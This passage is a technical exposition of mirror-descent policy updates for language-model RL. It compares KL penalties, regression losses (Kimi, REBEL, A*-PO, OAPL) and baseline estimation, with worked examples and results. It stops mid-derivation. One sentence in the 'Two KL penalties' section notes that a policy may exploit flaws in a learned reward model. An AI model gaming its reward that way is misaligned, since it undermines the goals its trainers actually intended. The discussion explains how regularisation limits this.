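The KL divergence in the last row follows from the definition. The +1 in the dual coordinate contributes the sum of π(y) − π′(y), which is zero because each policy's probabilities sum to one, leaving the sum of π(y) log[π(y)/π′(y)]. For the policies (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), the KL divergence is about 0.19, while the divergence generated by the squared norm, which is half the squared Euclidean distance, is 0.09.

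A mirror descent step translates the current policy into dual coordinates, adds η times the gradient of the objective there, and translates the result back. If the result is not a probability distribution, the step ends by moving to the nearest one, as measured by the Bregman divergence. For a single prompt the objective is Σ π(y) r(x, y), so its gradient with respect to the probabilities is simply the list of rewards. The same step has a second description, which reinforcement learning papers use more often. The new policy π_{t+1} is the one that maximises

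E[r(x, y)] − (1/η) D(π, π_t)

where the average is over answers from π.

With the squared norm, the step adds ηr to the probabilities, which then no longer add up to one. With negative entropy, it adds ηr to their logarithms, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores back into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Negative entropy is the natural choice for a language model, which already computes its token probabilities with a softmax. *Policy as Data* (2026) accordingly treats the action probabilities as the original coordinates and the logits, the scores that go into the softmax, as the dual ones.

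### The update with the KL divergence

With negative entropy as the mirror map, the maximisation has an exact solution, which Xu and colleagues take as the ideal update for a language model:

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) exp(η r(x, y)) / Z_t(x)

The normalising constant Z_t(x) is the average of exp(ηr) over answers from π_t. (Estimating it from a few samples is hard, and the next section deals with that.)

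To see why this policy is the best one, take the logarithm of the formula and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = (1/η) [log π_{t+1}(y|x) − log π_t(y|x) + log Z_t(x)]

Substituting this into the objective for an arbitrary policy π cancels the terms in log π_t and leaves

E[r(x, y)] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t) = (1/η) [log Z_t(x) − KL(π‖π_{t+1})]

Only the last term depends on π. It is a divergence, so it is zero if π equals π_{t+1} and positive otherwise. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same problem as minimising the KL divergence to a known target.

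The update multiplies probabilities, but in logarithms it is an addition:

log π_{t+1}(y|x) = log π_t(y|x) + η r(x, y) − log Z_t(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers. If answer a has a reward 1 higher than answer b, the logarithm of π(a|x)/π(b|x) rises by exactly η, whatever their probabilities were. The exact step also doesn't need a baseline, because subtracting b(x) from every reward changes the numerator and Z_t(x) by the same factor, so the new policy is the same. If rewards are 0 or 1, the step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so a correct answer that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely.

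### Rare correct answers

Suppose a policy answers a prompt correctly 10% of the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and η = 1. The normalising constant is 0.9 + 0.1e, or about 1.17. The step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by e/1.17, or 2.32, and that of each wrong answer by 0.85, which raises the success rate from 10% to 23%.

Several steps are easier to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. The log-odds start at −2.20 and rise by 1 at each step. The last column of the table shows an ordinary gradient step with learning rate 1 on the toy policy, whose single weight θ is its log-odds.

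| Step | Log-odds, mirror descent | Success, mirror descent | Success, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.20 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | −1.20 | 23% | 11% |
| 2 | −0.20 | 45% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 69% | 13% |
| 4 | 1.80 | 86% | 14% |
| 5 | 2.80 | 94% | 16% |

Mirror descent passes 90% at the fifth step and gradient ascent at the 27th. The gradient of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so a gradient ascent step raises the log-odds by 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time, by 0.09 at 10% and by 0.001 at 0.1%. Getting from 0.1% to 10% takes mirror descent five steps and gradient ascent about a thousand. Gradient ascent is slow for the same reason when every answer has its own score. *Policy Gradient Methods for RL in General Spaces* (2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the gradient for each score as the answer's probability times its advantage, so the score of a very improbable answer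 barely changes.

The comparison puts gradient ascent at a slight disadvantage, because a step size of 1 and a learning rate of 1 aren't equivalent, and the learning rate could be larger. But no single learning rate works well at every success rate. A rate of 1,000 would raise the log-odds by about 1 at a success rate of 0.1% and by 250 at a success rate of 50%.

A more serious caveat is that the exact mirror step uses the reward of every possible answer, whereas in practice the policy has to produce a correct answer before that answer can be rewarded. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 64 answers contains a correct one only 6% of the time, regardless of the update rule.

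### The natural policy gradient

One can also get the mirror descent step by correcting the ordinary gradient. In 2001 Kakade proposed the natural policy gradient, which follows the direction of steepest ascent when the length of a step is the KL divergence between the old and new policies, not the distance between their weights. For a small change d in the weights, that divergence is approximately ½ dᵀFd. Here F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of s sᵀ over sampled answers, with s = ∇log π(y|x). The natural step multiplies the gradient by the inverse of this matrix:

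θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η F⁻¹ ∇J

In the toy policy, F is a single number, p(1 − p). The gradient is also p(1 − p), so dividing it by F gives 1, and the log-odds rise by η at every step, as in mirror descent. With large groups, GRPO divides the gradient by the square root of F instead, so the log-odds rise by about 0.3η at a success rate of 10% and 0.03η at 0.1%.

*Policy Gradient Methods for RL in General Spaces* proves that the agreement extends beyond the toy case to log-linear policies, whose features are fixed. The proof uses least squares to find the weights w for which ⟨w, s⟩ is closest to the advantage, on average over the policy's own actions. These weights equal F⁻¹∇J, up to a constant factor. The natural step is therefore a mirror descent step that uses this linear fit instead of the true advantage. If the features can reproduce every advantage, it is identical to the mirror descent step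 that uses the true advantage.

For a neural network, the features change as the weights change, so the match holds only for small steps. The natural gradient is also hard to compute, because the matrix F has one row and one column for each weight, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a 7-billion-parameter model. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, uses the natural gradient, so it needs the inverse of F, or an approximation to it, at every update. It then shortens the step until the KL divergence is below a set limit.

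### From convex optimisation to whole answers

Nemirovsky and Yudin published mirror descent in 1983 as a method for convex optimisation. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) applied it directly to policies in reinforcement learning, maximising the reward minus 1/η times a Bregman divergence from the latest iterate. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, built a general theory for a wide class of convex penalties. They analysed how errors accumulate over iterations, and their framework covers TRPO and several other algorithms as special cases. Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, adapted the method to neural networks. Lan (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, and Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved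 convergence rates for the exact method and some inexact versions.

All these authors had sequential problems in mind, such as controlling a robot, where an action affects later states and later rewards. The immediate reward is then the wrong thing to put in the exponent. Its place goes to the action value Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and following the current policy from then on. Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, write the update as

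π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) exp(η Q_t(s, a))

The update requires Q_t, which is usually estimated by training a critic or by running the policy many times from each state. The estimates also go out of date, because Q_t depends on the policy's later actions, which every update changes.

Neither problem arises when a whole answer is a single action and the model uses no tools, because the action value then equals the reward. The reward for a given answer also stays the same throughout training, which has two useful consequences.

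First, the objective becomes much simpler. In a sequential problem, as Lan notes, the expected reward is highly nonconvex in the policy, because the probabilities of successive actions multiply each other. Lan and Xiao both had to get round this with a lemma that expresses the difference in performance between two policies through the action values of one of them. With whole answers, the expected reward is a plain weighted sum of the probabilities, and the original theory of mirror descent for convex problems applies. (It is still nonconvex in the network's weights.)

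Second, the sizes of exact steps add. After t steps the policy is proportional to π_0(y|x) exp(tηr(x, y)), so five steps at η = 1 give the same policy as one step at η = 5. If trainers could compute the step exactly, they would need only one. They take many because the samples come from the current policy and give little information about policies far from it.

Action values still appear in the mathematics, because the model writes one token at a time and the whole-answer update implies an update for each token. The token update multiplies the token's probability by the average of exp(ηr) over all the ways π_t might finish the answer after that token, then normalises. That average is a kind of value for a partial answer, but nobody has to compute it, because fitting the probabilities of whole answers accounts for it implicitly.

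### What a neural policy can do

A policy stored as a table with one entry per answer could take the exact mirror descent step, but a language model can't, because there are far too many possible answers to set each one's probability separately and their probabilities all depend on the same weights. Raising the probability of one correct proof also changes the probabilities of similar proofs, including wrong ones, and of answers to other prompts.

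Tomar and colleagues therefore treat the penalised reward as an objective for ordinary training. At each iteration they hold π_t fixed, take several stochastic gradient steps on

E[A(s, a)] − (1/η) KL(π_θ‖π_t)

and call the result π_{t+1}. Here A is the advantage, which gives the same exact step as the action value because the two differ by a constant in each state. One gradient step would not be enough. At the start π_θ equals π_t, where the KL divergence is at its minimum and has zero gradient, so the first step is a plain policy gradient step and the penalty has no effect on it.

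The toy policy shows how much this matters. The gradient of its penalised objective is

p(1 − p) [1 − (θ − θ_t)/η]

This is zero when θ has risen by η, so the training has the right target. But the factor p(1 − p) remains. With p = 0.1, η = 1 and a learning rate of 1, it takes 16 gradient steps to cover 90% of the distance to the target. The exact step is not slowed when an answer is rare, but an optimiser that approaches that step by plain gradient ascent loses much of this advantage.

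Results from control tasks are mixed. On simulated robots, Tomar and colleagues' algorithm did as well as or better than TRPO, PPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a popular method that also rewards randomness in the policy. They concluded that TRPO's hard limit on the KL divergence is unnecessary for good performance. They also found that TRPO consistently outperformed PPO, contrary to common belief.

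Neumann and colleagues had less encouraging results. They derived mirror descent versions of three existing algorithms that learn action values, one of them SAC, and found no significant gain over the originals. The new versions worked with a somewhat wider range of step sizes. Taking more gradient steps per iteration, which should bring the policy closer to the exact mirror step, did not help. Both studies trained small networks on control problems, mostly with learned critics, so they provide little evidence about language models with exact rewards. They do suggest that following the exact mirror step more closely does not necessarily improve performance.

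### Measuring the error in dual space

The network can only approximate the target, so the choice of error measure matters. Let f(y) be the score that the network gives to answer y before the softmax. The ideal scores are the dual coordinates log π_t(y|x) + ηr(x, y). An earlier method, Approximate Mirror Policy Optimization (AMPO), minimises the sum of squared differences between f(y) and the ideal scores.

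This measure ignores how much each score matters to the policy. Suppose the network's score is too high by 1 for an answer whose target probability is one in a million. The squared error is 1, but the policy has hardly changed, and its KL divergence from the target is about 0.000001. The same error on an answer with a target probability of 0.5 also has a squared error of 1, but it raises that answer's probability to 0.73, which gives a divergence of 0.11. Adding 10 to every score also changes the squared error a great deal but leaves the policy unchanged.

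Xiong, Fazel and Xiao (2024), in *Dual Approximation Policy Optimization*, measure the error with a Bregman divergence made for dual coordinates. It comes from the conjugate of the mirror map, Φ*(z) = max over π of [⟨z, π⟩ − Φ(π)]. For negative entropy over probability distributions, the conjugate is log Σ exp(z(y)), and its gradient is the softmax. They prove that the divergence between two sets of scores under Φ* equals the divergence between the corresponding policies under Φ, with the order reversed. With negative entropy, then, the loss is

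KL(π_θ‖π_{t+1})

where π_{t+1} is the exact target. By the identity used above to derive the target, minimising this loss is the same as maximising the penalised reward. So for softmax policies, Dual Approximation Policy Optimization with the KL divergence is the algorithm of Tomar and colleagues. What it adds is a convergence proof.

The theorem bounds the gap between the policy's expected total reward and the best possible one. After K iterations,

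gap ≤ (1 − 1/ϑ)ᴷ × (initial gap + C₀) + error floor

where C₀ depends on how far the first policy is from the optimal one. This is a linear rate, which in optimisation means that the gap shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. With ϑ = 2 it halves each time, until it reaches the floor.

The conditions are demanding. The step size must start above 1 and grow at every iteration by a factor of at least ϑ/(ϑ − 1), where ϑ bounds how much more often one policy visits a state than another. With ϑ = 2, the step size must at least double each time. With a constant step size, the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/K. The critic's average error must stay below some ε_critic, and the KL divergence from the target must stay below η_t ε_actor. Finally, for some constant C, neither the optimal policy nor the previous one can make any action more than C times as likely as the new policy does.

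Some of this gets easier with whole answers. The prompts come from a fixed dataset, so every policy "visits" them equally often, and with exact rewards the critic's error is zero. The floor is then

ϑ²(1 + C)(ε_actor + √(2ε_actor))

and it is the weak point. If the policy solves the hardest prompt 10% of the time, C has to be around 10. With ϑ = 2, getting the floor down to 0.1 on a reward between 0 and 1 takes an ε_actor of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, and no language model training run is likely to fit its targets that closely. The theorem explains why the method can converge quickly when the fit is good, but it gives no useful number for a real language model.

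In experiments on simulated robots, the method performed about as well as SAC, whether it took one gradient step per iteration or ten. This was expected, because Xiong and colleagues show that SAC is a special case of the method. AMPO learned nothing useful on any task, though they acknowledge that their implementation may not have been the best possible. When they changed AMPO to use the squared norm for the target as well as for the error, it learned on three tasks but remained far behind. These results support the argument for measuring errors in a way that fits the mirror map. They are weaker evidence against squared errors in general, because a squared loss can also weight each answer by how often the policy samples it, which removes much of the problem with improbable answers.

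### Two KL penalties

Papers on language models often refer to "the KL penalty" without stating whether the reference is the latest policy π_t, as in mirror descent, or the base model π_0. The two penalties have the same form but different effects. Here β is the weight of the penalty towards the base model, and 1/η is still the weight of the penalty towards the latest policy.

A penalty for moving away from the latest policy limits the speed of training but doesn't change the policy that training converges to. Each exact step adds η to the log-odds of success, with no limit on the total, so the success rate approaches 100%. A penalty for moving away from the base model does change the final policy. The best policy becomes proportional to π_0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), so the log-odds can rise by only 1/β in total, however long training lasts.

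A trainer can also apply both. Lan analyses such an update, and it too has an exact solution. If L_t is the log-odds of success after t steps, then for rewards of 0 or 1

L_{t+1} = (L_t + ηβL_0 + η)/(1 + ηβ)

The table follows the prompt that the policy initially solves 10% of the time.

| Step | Latest policy only, η = 1 | Base model only, β = 1 | Both, η = 1 and β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
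| 1 | 23% | 23% | 20% |
| 2 | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| 3 | 69% | 23% | 44% |
| 5 | 94% | 23% | 62% |
| Limit | 100% | 23% | 86% |

The two columns with a single penalty have the same first step, because the latest policy is still the base model. After that, they differ only in whether the trainer resets the reference policy. Mirror descent solves the problem with the base model as reference, makes the solution the new reference, and solves again.

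SAC belongs with the methods that use a fixed reference policy. Tomar and colleagues show that their algorithm becomes SAC if the KL penalty measures divergence from the uniform policy, which gives every action the same probability, instead of from the latest policy. The KL divergence from the uniform policy is a constant minus the entropy, so penalising it is equivalent to SAC's bonus for entropy.

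The choice of penalty depends on how much one trusts the reward. If a learned reward model has a flaw that the policy can exploit, a penalty towards the latest policy only delays this, while a penalty towards the base model limits it permanently. With a reliable verifier, the penalty towards the base model mostly limits the success rate. Lan's analysis offers a compromise in which the weight of the fixed reference shrinks during training, so that it stabilises the early steps without changing the final policy.

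## Fitting the mirror descent update by regression

The exact mirror descent step assigns a new probability to every answer. Instead of climbing the penalised reward towards that step, a trainer can treat the new probabilities as targets and fit the policy to them by least squares. The targets come from the logarithm of the exact update, rearranged:

(1/η) log[π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] = r(x, y) − b*(x), where b*(x) = (1/η) log Z_t(x)

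The left side is the change in the answer's log probability, divided by η. The right side is the reward minus a baseline that depends only on the prompt. For a policy π that is still training, write u(y) for the same scaled change, (1/η) log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)]. The loss is

L(π) = average of [u(y) − (r(x, y) − b*(x))]²

and it is zero when π equals π_{t+1}.

For the prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time, with η = 1, b* is 0.159, so the target for u is 0.841 for a correct answer and −0.159 for a wrong one. These targets are the logarithms of 2.32 and 0.85, the factors by which the exact step multiplies the probabilities of correct and wrong answers.

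A gradient step on this loss looks much like a policy gradient step. Up to a constant, each sampled answer moves the weights along

(r(x, y) − b*(x) − u(y)) ∇log π(y|x)

At the start u is zero, which leaves the ordinary policy gradient with b* as the baseline. As a correct answer becomes more probable, its u rises and the gradient raising its probability shrinks. This gradient reaches zero at the target and reverses if the policy overshoots. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) uses this to argue against the clipping in PPO and GRPO. Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, and if that step is too large, an answer outside the clipping band contributes no gradient that could bring the policy back.

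### Training on old answers

The policy gradient needs importance ratios to correct for answers sampled from another policy. Suppose the toy policy with a single weight succeeds 10% of the time, but the answers come from a version that succeeds 50% of the time. Without the correction or a baseline, the gradient estimate averages 0.45 instead of 0.09.

The regression loss needs no such correction. At π_{t+1} the error is zero for every answer, so the loss has the same minimum whichever policy generated the answers, as long as that policy gives every answer a nonzero probability. The trainer can therefore take many gradient steps on one batch, or generate answers on one set of machines while training on another.

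This argument assumes that the network can match every target. A real network has to trade errors on some answers against errors on others, and the answers that appear most often in the data then have the most influence on the fit. The argument also assumes that b* is correct. With any other baseline, the target probabilities don't add up to one, so no policy can match them all, and the best compromise depends on the data.

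If the answers come from the current policy, an error in b* matters much less, because b* then acts as an ordinary baseline and affects only the noise in the gradient estimate.

### Why the normalising constant is hard to estimate

The baseline b* is 1/η times the logarithm of the average of exp(ηr) over answers from π_t. When η is small, b* is close to the mean reward plus η/2 times the variance of the reward. As η grows, it approaches the highest reward any answer can get. The table is for the prompt with a success rate of 10%.

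| η | b* | Mean reward | Success rate after the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.1 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.1 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.1 | 99.96% |

The obvious estimate replaces the average over all answers with an average over the group:

b̂ = (1/η) log[(1/G) Σ exp(η rⱼ)]

At η = 10, this estimate depends almost entirely on whether the group contains a correct answer. A group of 16 contains no correct answer 18.5% of the time.

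| Correct answers in 16 | Probability | b̂ | Target factor for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% | 0 | (none in the group) |
| 1 | 32.9% | 0.723 | 16 |
| 2 | 27.5% | 0.792 | 8 |
| 3 | 14.2% | 0.833 | 5.3 |

The right factor is 10. With k correct answers, the estimated factor is about 16/k, as if the policy's success rate were exactly k/16. For k = 1, applying it to all correct answers would raise their total probability from 10% to 160%. The estimate used to compute this factor is also too low on average (0.63 instead of 0.770), because the logarithm is concave. Its standard deviation is 0.31, about four times that of the group's mean reward, and any error in it is multiplied by η in the target for the log probability.

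Leaving each answer's own reward out of its baseline, as RLOO does, makes the baseline independent of the answer but does not remove the instability. Xu and colleagues use this version in their analysis. If a group of 16 has one correct answer, the other 15 rewards are all zero, so the baseline for the correct answer is zero. At η = 10, the target is to make that answer about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable.

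### Using the mean reward

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, avoids the exponentials by using the group's mean reward as the baseline. It introduced the algorithm with Kimi K1.5 and kept it as the foundation for K2. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives the loss as the average, over the answers to a prompt, of

[r(x, yᵢ) − mean(r) − τ log(π(yᵢ|x)/π_old(yᵢ|x))]²

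Here π_old is the previous policy, which generated the answers, and τ is 1/η. The first gradient step uses the same advantages as Dr. GRPO. In later steps, the log ratio limits how far the policy moves from π_old, so the loss needs no clipping. The mean reward is a good substitute for b* when η is small. For larger η, this substitution changes the minimum of the loss, and the next section derives the new minimum.

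K2 has about a trillion parameters. Its weights and gradients together take about 6 TB of GPU memory in training, so a critic of the same size would add about another 6 TB.

The report also describes how Moonshot sets a maximum number of tokens for each type of task, and cuts off and penalises answers that exceed it. A second loss term, on hand-picked examples, guards against forgetting. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, starts high and falls during training. Moonshot also selects problems of moderate difficulty, judged by how often the model solves them before reinforcement learning. Generation of very long answers can pause and resume in the next iteration, so a finished answer may contain text from more than one policy.

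The description of the algorithm doesn't give the number of answers per prompt or the value of τ, so outsiders can't tell how far K2's baseline was from b*. The report also doesn't compare the loss with GRPO or PPO. K2's scores, such as 49.5% on AIME 2025, show that the recipe works for a very large model, but not how much the loss contributed.

### Cancelling the constant

The normalising constant cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, and b* cancels with it. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use this to fit the difference in rewards between two answers y and y′:

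[(u(y) − u(y′)) − (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))]²

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs labelled better and worse, relies on the same cancellation. Unlike DPO, REBEL uses the size of the reward gap, not just its sign. At each iteration, it samples new pairs, minimises this loss, and uses the resulting policy as the new reference.

In the toy policy, a pair with one right and one wrong answer has the loss [(θ − θ_t)/η − 1]². The loss is smallest when the weight θ equals θ_t + η, which is exactly the mirror descent step. For larger models, Gao and colleagues show that if one replaces u with its linear approximation in the weights and solves the least-squares problem exactly, the solution is a natural policy gradient step. REBEL itself uses ordinary gradient descent on the loss, so it avoids the Fisher matrix.

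The loss constrains only the difference between the two answers' log probabilities, so both answers can become less probable without increasing the loss, as long as that difference matches its target. The mean-reward loss doesn't allow this, because it has a separate target for each answer.

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) applies the same idea to whole groups. At the exact solution r(x, y) − u(y) equals b* for every answer, so the group's average of this quantity can serve as the baseline:

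b̂ = (1/G) Σ (rⱼ − uⱼ)

Before the first gradient step, every u is zero and the estimate is the mean reward. As the policy approaches its targets, the estimate moves towards b*. For the prompt with a 10% success rate and η = 10, the estimate should start near 0.1 and end near 0.770.

This loss is closely related to REBEL's. Write vᵢ for uᵢ − rᵢ. With the group average as baseline, the loss adds up the squared distances of the vᵢ from their mean, and

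Σ (vᵢ − mean(v))² = (1/G) × the sum of (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all pairs

Each term on the right is REBEL's loss for one pair. Averaging over the group is therefore the same as comparing every pair of answers, and for G = 2 the group loss differs from REBEL's only by a factor of 2.

Neither loss requires answers from the reference policy, but the estimate b̂ with exponentials does, because Z_t is an average over that policy's answers. The group average therefore suits a replay buffer, which stores answers from many earlier policies. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, some machines fill the buffer while a trainer draws from it, favouring recent answers or those with high rewards. The system cut training time by a factor of 4 or more. That gain comes largely from running generation and training in parallel, so it is better evidence for using old data than for this way of estimating b*.

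In Gao and colleagues' main experiment, Pythia models of three sizes learned to summarise Reddit posts, each using a reward model of the same size. GPT-4 compared 600 of each model's summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the share of model summaries that GPT-4 preferred, averaged over three seeds for REBEL.

| Model size | Iterative DPO | PPO | RLOO, four answers | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
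| 1.4 billion | 47.2% | 51.7% | – | 55.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 63.1% | 67.4% | – | 70.2% |
| 6.9 billion | – | 77.6% | 77.9% | 78.1% |

The most informative comparison is with iterative DPO, which follows the same procedure as REBEL but replaces the squared loss with DPO's loss on labels of which answer is better. The gap of 7 to 8 points therefore measures how much REBEL gains from using the size of the reward difference. REBEL's lead over PPO is smaller, and at 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters REBEL also moved somewhat further from the starting model. At 6.9 billion parameters REBEL, PPO and RLOO are practically tied, and the figures for PPO and RLOO come from other papers. REBEL was faster and used less memory than either PPO or RLOO with four answers, as expected, since it has no critic and samples only two answers.

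The chat results are mixed. Gao and colleagues compared REBEL with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA), which also fits log probabilities by least squares but treats b* as a constant. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and used the same reward model and prompts. REBEL scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions (8.06 against 7.43), and on AlpacaEval after a correction for length (17.3% against 14.7%). APA scored higher on AlpacaEval without that correction (14.2% against 12.8%).

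In another test, Gao and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and paired the best with the worst. One round raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 22.9% to 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for DPO on the same data. Two more rounds raised it only to 49.7%, and the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, fell from 34.5 to 30.0. They suspect that the model overfitted to the prompts.

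### Computing the baseline in advance

If the reference policy never changes, neither does b*. One can then estimate it once for every training prompt. A*-PO, from Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, does this in two stages. The base model first writes N answers to each prompt, and the estimate with exponentials turns their rewards into one stored number, b̂(x). The policy then trains with a single new answer per prompt on the loss

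[(1/η) log(π(y|x)/π_0(y|x)) − (r(x, y) − b̂(x))]²

where π_0 is the base model. The first stage needs no gradients, so it can run on fast generation software. It also identifies problems that the base model never solves. If the base model solves a problem at least 5% of the time, 50 answers contain a correct one with a probability of 92%.

In practice, Brantley and colleagues estimate the baseline with η = 2 but train with η = 1,000. For a success rate of 10%, the stored baseline should therefore be about 0.25, while the exact b* for training is 0.998. This mismatch does little harm in A*-PO because the answers come from the current policy or one close to it, so the baseline mainly affects the noise.

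It still has to be a good baseline for single answers. On MATH, with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose with N and levelled off at about N = 8. Accuracy also improved as the baseline's η rose from 0, where the baseline is the base model's mean reward, to 8. This is probably because the policy soon does better than the base model, so a higher baseline matches it better for most of training.

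The main experiments trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 MATH problems with four H100 GPUs. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with accuracy on MATH500, a test set of 500 problems:

| Method | Training time | Peak memory | KL from the base model | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.5 hours | 93% | 0.133 | 74.4% |
| GRPO | 20.2 hours | 78% | 0.172 | 73.2% |
| REBEL | 14.7 hours | 99% | 0.124 | 74.6% |
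| A*-PO | 11.0 hours | 77% | 0.078 | 76.2% |

A*-PO clearly saves time, but whether it is more accurate is less clear. Accuracy measured on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points, and with the smaller models GRPO or REBEL scored slightly higher than A*-PO. GRPO also ran with only two answers per prompt, far fewer than usual. Larger groups would probably have improved its gradients but made it even slower.

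A*-PO kept its speed advantage on long answers. Brantley and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 5,000 problems, with up to 16,384 tokens of context. Training took 49 hours with A*-PO, 88 with PPO and 90 with GRPO, while REBEL ran out of memory. Average accuracy on four competition sets was 21.6% for A*-PO, 21.5% for PPO and 21.0% for GRPO. PPO solved 55.0% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 50.8% for A*-PO.

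### Learning the baseline, and what counts as a value function

One can also train a second network to predict b* from the prompt. Ritter and colleagues attribute this approach to Richemond and colleagues (2024) and note that the extra network can require substantial resources. The loss is the same squared error, minimised over both networks. For a given policy, the best prediction for a prompt is the average of r − u, which the group average also estimates. The network is useful when the data contain only one answer per prompt. There is then no group to average, but the network can generalise from similar prompts.

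This network is a value function. By the identity used to derive the mirror descent step, b*(x) is the maximum of E[r(x, y)] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t) over all policies π on prompt x. Reinforcement learning papers call this a soft value, and both Brantley and colleagues and Ritter and colleagues write it as V*. Every method in this section therefore uses, estimates or cancels a value, but only the last one trains a network to predict it.

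| Method | What takes the place of b* | Reference policy | Network for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAPL | Log of the group's average exp(ηr), over η | Reset at intervals | No |
| Kimi K1.5 and K2 | Group's mean reward | Reset every iteration | No |
| REBEL | Nothing, because b* cancels | Reset every iteration | No |
| Trajectory balance | Group's average of r − u | Base model in the standard form | No |
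| A*-PO | Stored estimate for each prompt | Base model, fixed | No |
| Richemond and colleagues | Learned prediction | Base model, fixed | Yes |

A*-PO comes close to having a value function, since it stores a value estimate for every training prompt. But these estimates need no training and can't predict the value of a new prompt or a partial answer. Ritter and colleagues describe their method, OAPL, as value learning, with the policy's own log ratio as the learned estimate of the advantage. It still belongs with the methods that have no value function, because the only network it trains is the policy. Moonshot calls one component of its K2 model a critic, but this component ranks finished answers to subjective prompts, so in the terms used here it is a reward model.

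As the previous section showed, a fixed reference limits how far the log-odds of success can rise. With η = 1,000, as in A*-PO, that limit is too high to matter. The choice of reference also affects speed, and the convergence guarantees of Huang and colleagues depend on resetting the reference.

### OAPL and very old data

OAPL (Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy) makes the most deliberate use of old answers. Large training systems use one program to generate text and another to compute gradients, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same answer even when their weights are identical. OAPL uses the generating program's policy as the reference, with the probabilities that program outputs. The training program minimises the squared loss using the group estimate of b*, and after every L updates it copies its weights to the generating program.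 It then discards all stored answers, because the estimate is valid only for answers from the current reference.

For mathematics, Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with eight answers per prompt. OAPL copied its weights every 50 updates, while the GRPO baseline used answers at most one iteration old and corrected them with importance ratios. Over three runs, OAPL had higher average accuracy on all three competition benchmarks with one, five or ten attempts per problem. OAPL's answers also stayed varied, while GRPO's entropy collapsed. OAPL still trained stably when it copied its weights every 100 updates (L = 100).

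The programming experiment used much older data. The researchers started from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, generated eight answers to every prompt, and dropped the prompts with no correct answer. They trained for about 400 updates without generating new answers, then sampled answers to 4,000 prompts from the resulting model and trained for four more passes over that data. On 279 LiveCodeBench problems, the final model matched or slightly outperformed DeepCoder, which other developers had trained from the same base with a variant of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 answers and DeepCoder about 650,000.

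Some experimental choices favoured OAPL. Ritter and colleagues picked the best of four checkpoints using the same LiveCodeBench problems on which they reported results. They couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6% and compared OAPL with the lower score they measured. In the mathematics experiments, they tried four combinations of settings for OAPL but report no similar search for GRPO's own settings.

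The experiments are also weaker evidence for estimating b* than one would expect from the derivation. Like A*-PO, OAPL uses two values of η, which it sets to 1 for the baseline and 1,000 for the loss. With η = 1 and rewards of 0 or 1, the estimated baseline is never more than 0.124 above the group's mean reward. If half the answers in a group are correct, the baseline is 0.62, and the regression target for each correct answer is a rise of 380 in log probability. The exact step with η = 1,000 would raise it by only 0.69, because correct answers already have half the probability and can at most double it.

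OAPL as tested is therefore close to the Kimi loss with very weak regularisation. Because it trains on old answers, the mismatch changes the solution as well as the noise. The results show that a model can learn through a squared loss from answers hundreds of updates old. Ritter and colleagues compared OAPL only with versions of GRPO, so it remains unclear whether the exponential estimate improves on the mean reward.

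## How a mean-reward baseline adds regularisation

The Kimi loss uses the mean reward as its baseline, whereas the exact mirror descent step uses b*. For a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time, with η = 10, the mean reward is 0.1 and b* is 0.770. In a February 2026 paper that later appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Xu and colleagues showed that, with unlimited data, the policy that minimises the Kimi loss solves a mirror descent problem with both the usual KL penalty and a second penalty that does not appear explicitly in the loss.

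### The policy that minimises the loss

For a single prompt x, A(y) is the reward for answer y minus the mean reward, and ρ(y) = π(y|x)/π_t(y|x) is the importance ratio of the whole answer. The target for each answer is log ρ(y) = ηA(y).

No policy can meet all these targets, because ρ has to average 1 over answers from π_t. In the example, the targets are 9 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Meeting both would make the probabilities sum to 0.1e⁹ + 0.9e⁻¹, or about 811, instead of 1.

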